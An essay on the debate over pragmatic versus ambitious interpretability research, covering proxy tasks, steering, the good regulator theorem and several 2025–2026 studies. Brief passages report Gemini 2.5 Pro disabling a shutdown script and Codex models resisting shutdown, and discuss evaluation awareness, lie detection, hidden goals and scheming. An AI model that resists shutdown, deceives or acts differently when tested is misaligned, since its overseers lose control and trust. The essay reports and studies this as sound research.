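The team wants each project to have a distant goal, which it calls a North Star, and a proxy task that researchers can measure now and that should track the goal. If the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently in tests, the proxy task could be to suppress such behaviour in a current model. A proxy task is good if success at it would really persuade the researchers that they were closer to the goal. The argument for working this way has three premises:

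1. Interpretability researchers easily fool themselves, and measurable tasks help to prevent this.
2. On such tasks, simple methods often do at least as well as elaborate ones.
3. A partial understanding of a model has been enough for useful results.

The team concludes that more researchers should work on proxy tasks, starting with the simplest method and adding complexity only when that fails. It would keep reverse-engineering as one bet among several and judge it by what it achieves on tasks.

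The evidence about self-deception and simple methods comes largely from the team's own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. The researchers measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder's features reconstructed an activation, for a given number of active features. They reduced the error, but they couldn't say how much more useful a smaller error made the features.

The team learned more when it made predictions about tasks. Because people can interpret individual features, the team expected a classifier built from a few of them to work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe. It mostly did not. The features were more useful for unexpected discoveries, such as that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or place. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda distinguishes cases where researchers already know which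 concept they want from cases where they don't. When they do know, steering vectors and linear probes beat sparse autoencoders at detecting or changing it.

This experience shows that a task can expose a weakness that an internal measure misses. It is weaker evidence against elaborate methods in general. Jørgensen and Hansen found that sparse autoencoder features steer much better with accurate labels and properly tuned strengths, so part of their poor performance was fixable. Comparing methods by how well they steer an already known concept also favors simple methods.

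Google DeepMind's team claims that partial understanding is enough, and its main example is Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 against evaluation awareness. The example is awkward because nobody could directly check whether the steering vector had worked as intended. The team acknowledges that the vector might have contained concepts related to misbehaviour, and so caused the misbehaviour it seemed to uncover, but doubts that this happened.

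The team's own work on shutdown is better evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a command-line environment, with a warning that it would be shut down once it asked for the next problem. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found, without needing to examine its activations, that it had trouble reconciling conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

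The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with that instruction. The explanation was good enough for the model it came from, but the remedy didn't fully work on every other model. The original researchers still had a causal understanding of the behavior in Woodward's sense, because they could predict what would happen if they removed the conflict, and they confirmed the prediction by removing it. In this case, the pragmatic approach replaced a mechanistic explanation with a coarser one that was much easier to test.

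### When a proxy stops tracking its goal

According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes unreliable once people optimise for it. Google DeepMind warns that this applies to proxy tasks, and gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now".

Suppose that 90 of the 100 lies in a benchmark contain an admission, but that in real use only 20 of every 100 do. On the benchmark, the detector catches all 90 and 2 of the other 10, so it scores 92%. In real use, if it still catches a fifth of the other 80, it catches 20 + 16 = 36 of every 100. Tuning the detector further on the benchmark could make matters worse, because the easiest way to raise its score may be to make it more sensitive to admissions.

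The team advises researchers to attack their own proxies regularly, to ask how each one could diverge from the goal, and to test on different data. It doesn't specify when to do this, who should do it, or how anyone would notice a divergence they hadn't thought of. If a new generation of models stops writing admissions, the developer of the lie detector will keep seeing 92% unless she collects lies from the new models, and for that she needs another way to recognise a lie. When the goal concerns systems that don't exist yet, researchers can't check the proxy against it at all.

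An explanation of the detector could warn her earlier. If she knew that it responded to admissions, she could predict its failure as soon as models stopped writing them, without any labelled lies from the new models. She would have to be right about the detector, which she could check by deleting the admissions from her transcripts and counting how many lies it still caught. The team would accept this as a proxy task. The objection is therefore stronger against relying on one score than against a programme that also tests explanations of the score.

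### Results under new conditions

Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), published a few days after the team's announcement, defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks. Gao argues that people who know why an alignment method works can better judge whether it will keep working, or will at least get some warning before it fails. By comparison, someone who fixes software by changing settings until it runs doesn't know when it will break again.

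Gao also compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by printing a few values. Each experiment gives a little information, and the overall picture can be misleading. A debugger that shows the program's state at every step can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. This matters most when two hypotheses predict the same behaviour, as when a model behaves well either because it is well-meaning or because it is scheming.

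These are good reasons to want true explanations, and the Codex result illustrates the first. Whether the explanations must be complete is less clear. A full account of one network includes many details specific to it, and a rough pattern may apply better to other networks. Gao responds that researchers who understand small models thoroughly may find patterns that recur in larger ones.

There has been progress on small models. In 2022, researchers explained how GPT-2 Small picks the right name in sentences about Mary and John. They identified a circuit, a set of components that together produce the behaviour. It contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. Gao reports that newer circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, the newer circuits come from models that were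 trained to have simple circuits, not from an existing model like GPT-2 Small.

The ambitious programme also depends on proxies. Researchers can test a circuit by disabling everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour survives. Gao says every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests anyone has devised, so researchers use weaker tests and expect to replace them as flaws appear. People can optimise for these scores too, and a circuit that passes a weak test may still misdescribe the model.

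A commenter on Gao's post doubts that full understanding is possible. No one can hold all the detail of a large network in mind, and answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the network that could change the answer. Experiments on individual components can also mislead, because the rest of the network often compensates when researchers disable one. If defenders of the programme settle for well-supported partial explanations, the commenter sees little difference between it and the pragmatic programme.

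This reply is convincing about certainty, because nobody could ever trust a large model if trust required a complete explanation. But Gao can accept that and still hold that knowing more gives earlier warning. The pragmatic team expects dangerous systems to resemble current ones if they arrive soon, and wants research to be useful within about ten years. Someone who expects a very different kind of AI has more reason to prefer Gao's bet, although they would struggle to say which of today's explanations would still apply.

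### Whether metrics crowd out explanation

Methods that use a model's internals usually take more resources than a prompt. If laboratories judge both by the same score, they will keep the internal method only when it beats the prompt, and a study that explains why the prompt works will get no credit. The field could then accumulate effective methods while fewer people try to find out why they work. Even false explanations might score well. A tool that describes activations in words could help catch misbehaving models, and so be judged a success by its detection rate, even if parts of its descriptions were made up.

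One commenter on Google DeepMind's post complains more broadly that planning for impact steers people away from fundamental science, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. Another commenter replies that the vast majority of progress comes from modest practical steps, and that the "engineering" being criticized includes much of what people ordinarily call science.

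The team answers that a proxy task can measure understanding. In one experiment it cites, researchers finetuned a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. The team also says that a new method has to beat simple baselines, while an explanation that bears on safety only has to yield non-trivial predictions that come true. By these standards, a study that explained the prompt could count as progress.

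But the rules affect which explanations people will find. The team recommends exploring freely for about two weeks, then pausing to look for a proxy task. It also describes a project, supervised by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, that began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. The researchers spent a month or two on it before they found a direction that seemed to represent the character and could define measurable tasks. The team concedes that the project might have gone nowhere if they had started from proxy tasks. It attributes their success to good judgement and early access to new models, and doesn't expect most researchers to have both.

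Some researchers side with neither camp. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) credits the pragmatic camp with grounding its work in real behaviour and data, but argues that both camps miss something.

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, set out to prove that control requires modelling, which engineers at the time treated as optional. Steering is a way of controlling a language model, so their title appears to imply that good steering requires a model of how the language model works.

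The proof involves a system, a regulator and an outcome that depends on both. The usual example is a thermostat, which also appears in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*. Let S be the weather, R the setting of the heating and Z the temperature of the room. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

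Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcome is. It is 0 if the room always has the same temperature, and 1 bit if the room has two temperatures equally often.

Suppose that on cold days either of two heaters brings the room to 20°C, while leaving both off lets it fall to 15°C. On mild days the room is at 20°C with both off. The proof then has two steps:

1. An optimal regulator never mixes actions that lead to different outcomes in the same weather. If it sometimes left the heaters off on cold days, the room might be at 20°C on 70% of days and at 15°C on 30%, which gives an entropy of 0.88 bits. Using a heater more often on cold days could change the shares to 80% and 20%, and the entropy would fall to 0.72 bits. The first regulator was therefore not optimal.
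2. An optimal regulator could still choose between the two heaters at random, since both lead to 20°C. Always using the first one leaves the entropy unchanged and makes the regulator simpler.

The simplest optimal regulator therefore has one action for each state of the system, such as "first heater" for cold and "off" for mild. Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model of the system because its actions are a function of the system's states.

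That is a very weak sense of "model". In a cellar that stays at 12°C in all weathers, the simplest optimal regulator leaves the heating off every day. Its action is still a function of the weather, but a constant one that carries no information about the weather. The definition of success is weak too, because a room that is always at 35°C has zero entropy and so counts as a success.

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that a regulator can behave as if it first worked out the state of the system and then chose an action, without working out the state internally. Wentworth's modified theorem gives conditions under which an optimal regulator must build a model. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) argues that the original theorem has little direct use for neural networks because its premises are very unlikely to hold in real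 settings.

Even a stronger version of the theorem would not require the developer to explain anything. The theorem is about the regulator, which in steering is the code that adds αv, not the person who wrote it. Conant and Ashby allow that the model may have "simply developed as the regulator was improved". Evolution, for example, gave animals excellent control of their body temperature without any understanding of how it works.

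If the best correction differs from token to token, an optimal steering method has to vary with the model's state, and a constant steering vector αv does not. The steering method A-PSR varies its strength in this way, and Heyman and Vandeputte trained it without explaining how the model produces the behaviour.

A passage about cows in the paper gives a better argument for looking inside a model. A centre in a cow's brain makes the body generate more heat, but only after the blood has cooled. Nerves in the skin detect cold air and trigger the same response before the blood temperature changes. Conant and Ashby call the first kind of regulation error-controlled. Conant had shown in 1969 that it always leaves some variation, whereas regulation that responds to causes can in principle be perfect. A developer who corrects a model only after seeing bad answers is using error-controlled regulation.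 A reliable signal inside the model that precedes a bad answer would let her act sooner, even if she could not explain how it leads to the answer.

### Choosing heads by their causal role

Researchers can test whether better knowledge of a model produces better interventions. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, compared several ways of choosing which attention heads to steer. Their method starts with two prompts, such as "Talk in prose. What is time?" and "Talk in verse. What is time?", and the model's answer to each. They run the model on the prose prompt but copy in one head's output from the verse prompt, then calculate:

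effect of the head = log P(verse answer) − log P(prose answer)

A head with a high score makes the whole verse answer more likely relative to the prose one. The researchers ranked all the heads and steered the highest-scoring ones. They tested this on refusal, sycophancy and verse, in three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters. An output counted as a success only if a judge model gave it full marks for the concept, relevance and fluency.

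| How the researchers chose the heads | Average success |
|---|---|
| Copying in each head's output | 0.40 |
| A faster linear approximation of the same effect | 0.40 |
| Accuracy of a probe on each head | 0.34 |
| At random | 0.27 |
| Switching each head off | 0.26 |

The causal ranking beats the probes on average, but the type of causal test matters. Switching heads off is also a causal test, yet steering the heads it identified worked no better than steering random ones. It finds the heads the model needs to tell the two answers apart. A developer who wants to steer needs the heads that can push the model from one answer to the other, and copying finds those.

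The averages cover 120 combinations of steering strength and number of heads, many of them poor, so they don't show the best that each method can do. With a well-chosen strength, steering at most 5% of the heads succeeded at least 80% of the time in eight of the nine pairs of model and task. Sycophancy seemed the easiest task, and steering a random 3% of heads reached 100% success, but on new datasets success was only 10% to 30%.

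The advantage of causal ranking also depended on the steering method. At least one version of causal ranking beat the probes or the random choice in 94% of comparisons with difference-of-means vectors, but in 44% with vectors trained to produce the desired answer. Training can apparently make up for a poor choice of heads, as Wang and Veitch had found for truthfulness.

On some models and tasks, steering every head worked as well as steering only the selected ones. A developer with such a task could skip the localization. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues predict that localization will matter more for harder goals, such as controlling several concepts at once.

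### Repairing an agent that asks too much

Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, made a similar comparison for changes to the weights. They studied agents that ask needless questions. For example, a user says "Ship the draft addressed to Sam", and the agent asks which draft the user means even though only one is addressed to Sam. The experiments used a small artificial environment and five models that sometimes made this mistake and sometimes acted correctly.

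In each model, the researchers found a direction that controls whether the agent asks or acts. Moving the activation along it turned 72% to 100% of the needless questions into actions. They also found a direction that tracks whether the request is ambiguous. In four of the five models, this direction correctly marked the requests as clear even when the agent went on to ask. Altering it in two of those models had almost no effect on the decision. Someone who assumed that the agents misread the requests would have tried to improve their detection of ambiguity, which was already working.

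This knowledge led to a better intervention in Qwen2.5-3B. The researchers steered only when one direction indicated that the request was clear and the other indicated that the agent was about to ask a question. Failures per 200 episodes fell from 86–95 to 16–24 across three runs. Telling the model in its prompt not to ask unnecessary questions made an automated supervisor intervene more often in every run. Because the signals come before the question, this is the kind of regulation that the cow's skin makes possible.

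In Gemma, a vector for the general style of asking questions cut the supervisor's burden by 89%, compared with 63% for the vector for the decision itself. Knowledge of when to steer carried over between the two models, but the best steering direction differed.

The researchers then used the same corrections to finetune the weights in two ways. One changed only the layers around where they had located the decision, and the other changed all layers. To pass, a model had to halve the supervisor's interventions and its burden, keep nearly all its legitimate questions and lose no more than 5 points on a test of general ability.

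| Model | Runs passed, located layers only | Runs passed, all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Localized finetuning passed 4 of 13 runs, and ordinary finetuning passed 9. Steering at the chosen location changed the decision in every model, so the location was correct in that sense, but it was a reliable guide to the best weights to train only in Qwen. Localized finetuning made Gemma stop asking questions altogether, even when the request was ambiguous.

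Part of the reason may be the number of layers. When the researchers widened the trained band in Gemma, the model couldn't learn the corrections with three layers, and with 8 to 12 it learned the crude rule "never ask". It learned to act on clear requests and keep asking about unclear ones only when the band reached 18 of the 26 layers. The localized version therefore differs from the ordinary one in both capacity and location. Training equally wide bands elsewhere in the model would separate the effects of these two differences.

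Zavattari and colleagues also tried to predict which models would benefit from localized finetuning. After the results for Qwen and Gemma, they proposed that it works when the directions for the decision and for style are nearly perpendicular. OLMo met this condition, but localized finetuning failed on it. They then proposed a second rule based on how deep in the model the decision lies, and wrote down what each rule predicted for the next models. The two rules made different predictions for Phi-4, and both were wrong. They had agreed beforehand on when to stop, and did not fit a third rule to the same five models.

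Their simplest repair needed no knowledge of the weights. In an earlier version of the environment, three models asked a legitimate question, received the answer and then asked again in 45% to 67% of episodes. The software around the agent had not been showing it its own previous question. When the researchers corrected this, the problem disappeared in both models they retested. As with Gemini's resistance to shutdown, the useful explanation concerned the model's situation, and a researcher who started with the activations could have spent months on the wrong problem.

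### Protecting other facts with algebra

Null-space editing uses a precise understanding of one small part of the model to improve an intervention. AlphaEdit, the best-known method, treats an MLP matrix as a map from keys to values, as ROME does. It restricts each edit to changes that preserve the values of a chosen set of keys.

In the two-dimensional example used for ROME, the matrix W starts as the identity, and the edit has to turn the key (1, 0) into (0, 1). ROME's update also changed the value of the key (0.6, 0.8), from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4). To protect that key, the editor can build the update from the row vector (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with (0.6, 0.8) is zero:

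- The added matrix has rows (−1, 0.75) and (1, −0.75).
- Applied to (1, 0), it gives (−1, 1), so the new value is (0, 1), as required.
- Applied to (0.6, 0.8), it gives (0, 0), so that key keeps its value.

The protection follows from the algebra and would hold even if the matrix stored no facts. But it covers only the keys on the list. ROME's update did not change the value for the key (0, 1), but this update changes it from (0, 1) to (0.75, 0.25).

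An editor can therefore prevent a known side effect without knowing how the model recalls facts, if she knows which keys to protect. The algebra doesn't cover what happens to the old fact elsewhere in the model. This fits AlphaEdit's mixed record. It causes fewer side effects than earlier methods, but added context reverses its edits more easily than ROME's.

### What practitioners trust

In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) observed how people use explanations and results when they have both. They interviewed eight machine-learning researchers and engineers while each debugged two versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. One version misclassified objects when a misleading word appeared in the picture. The other shifted its predictions towards lower-status jobs when the person shown was a woman. Participants first saw only which features had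 contributed to a prediction, with example images to explain each feature. They could then use a slider to weaken or strengthen the features and see how the prediction changed.

When participants had only the explanations, two of the eight expressed strong trust in them because they seemed plausible and coherent. After using the slider, six based their trust on how the model had responded. One participant who had trusted the explanations for their consistency now valued being able to check them.

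All eight corrected both faults. One of them fixed the first fault on the fourth attempt without identifying either the problem or the feature responsible. Only one of the eight understood that the slider multiplied a feature's activation. Most of the others thought it changed the model's weights.

All the participants used the explanations first and the slider second, so the change in what they trusted may partly reflect practice. The faults were also easy to spot, and the participants corrected single images. Three participants said that fixing individual predictions doesn't guarantee that the fix will generalise, and three worried that changing one feature could disturb others. The only participant who had used steering before set the strictest condition, that a steering direction has to work across different datasets.
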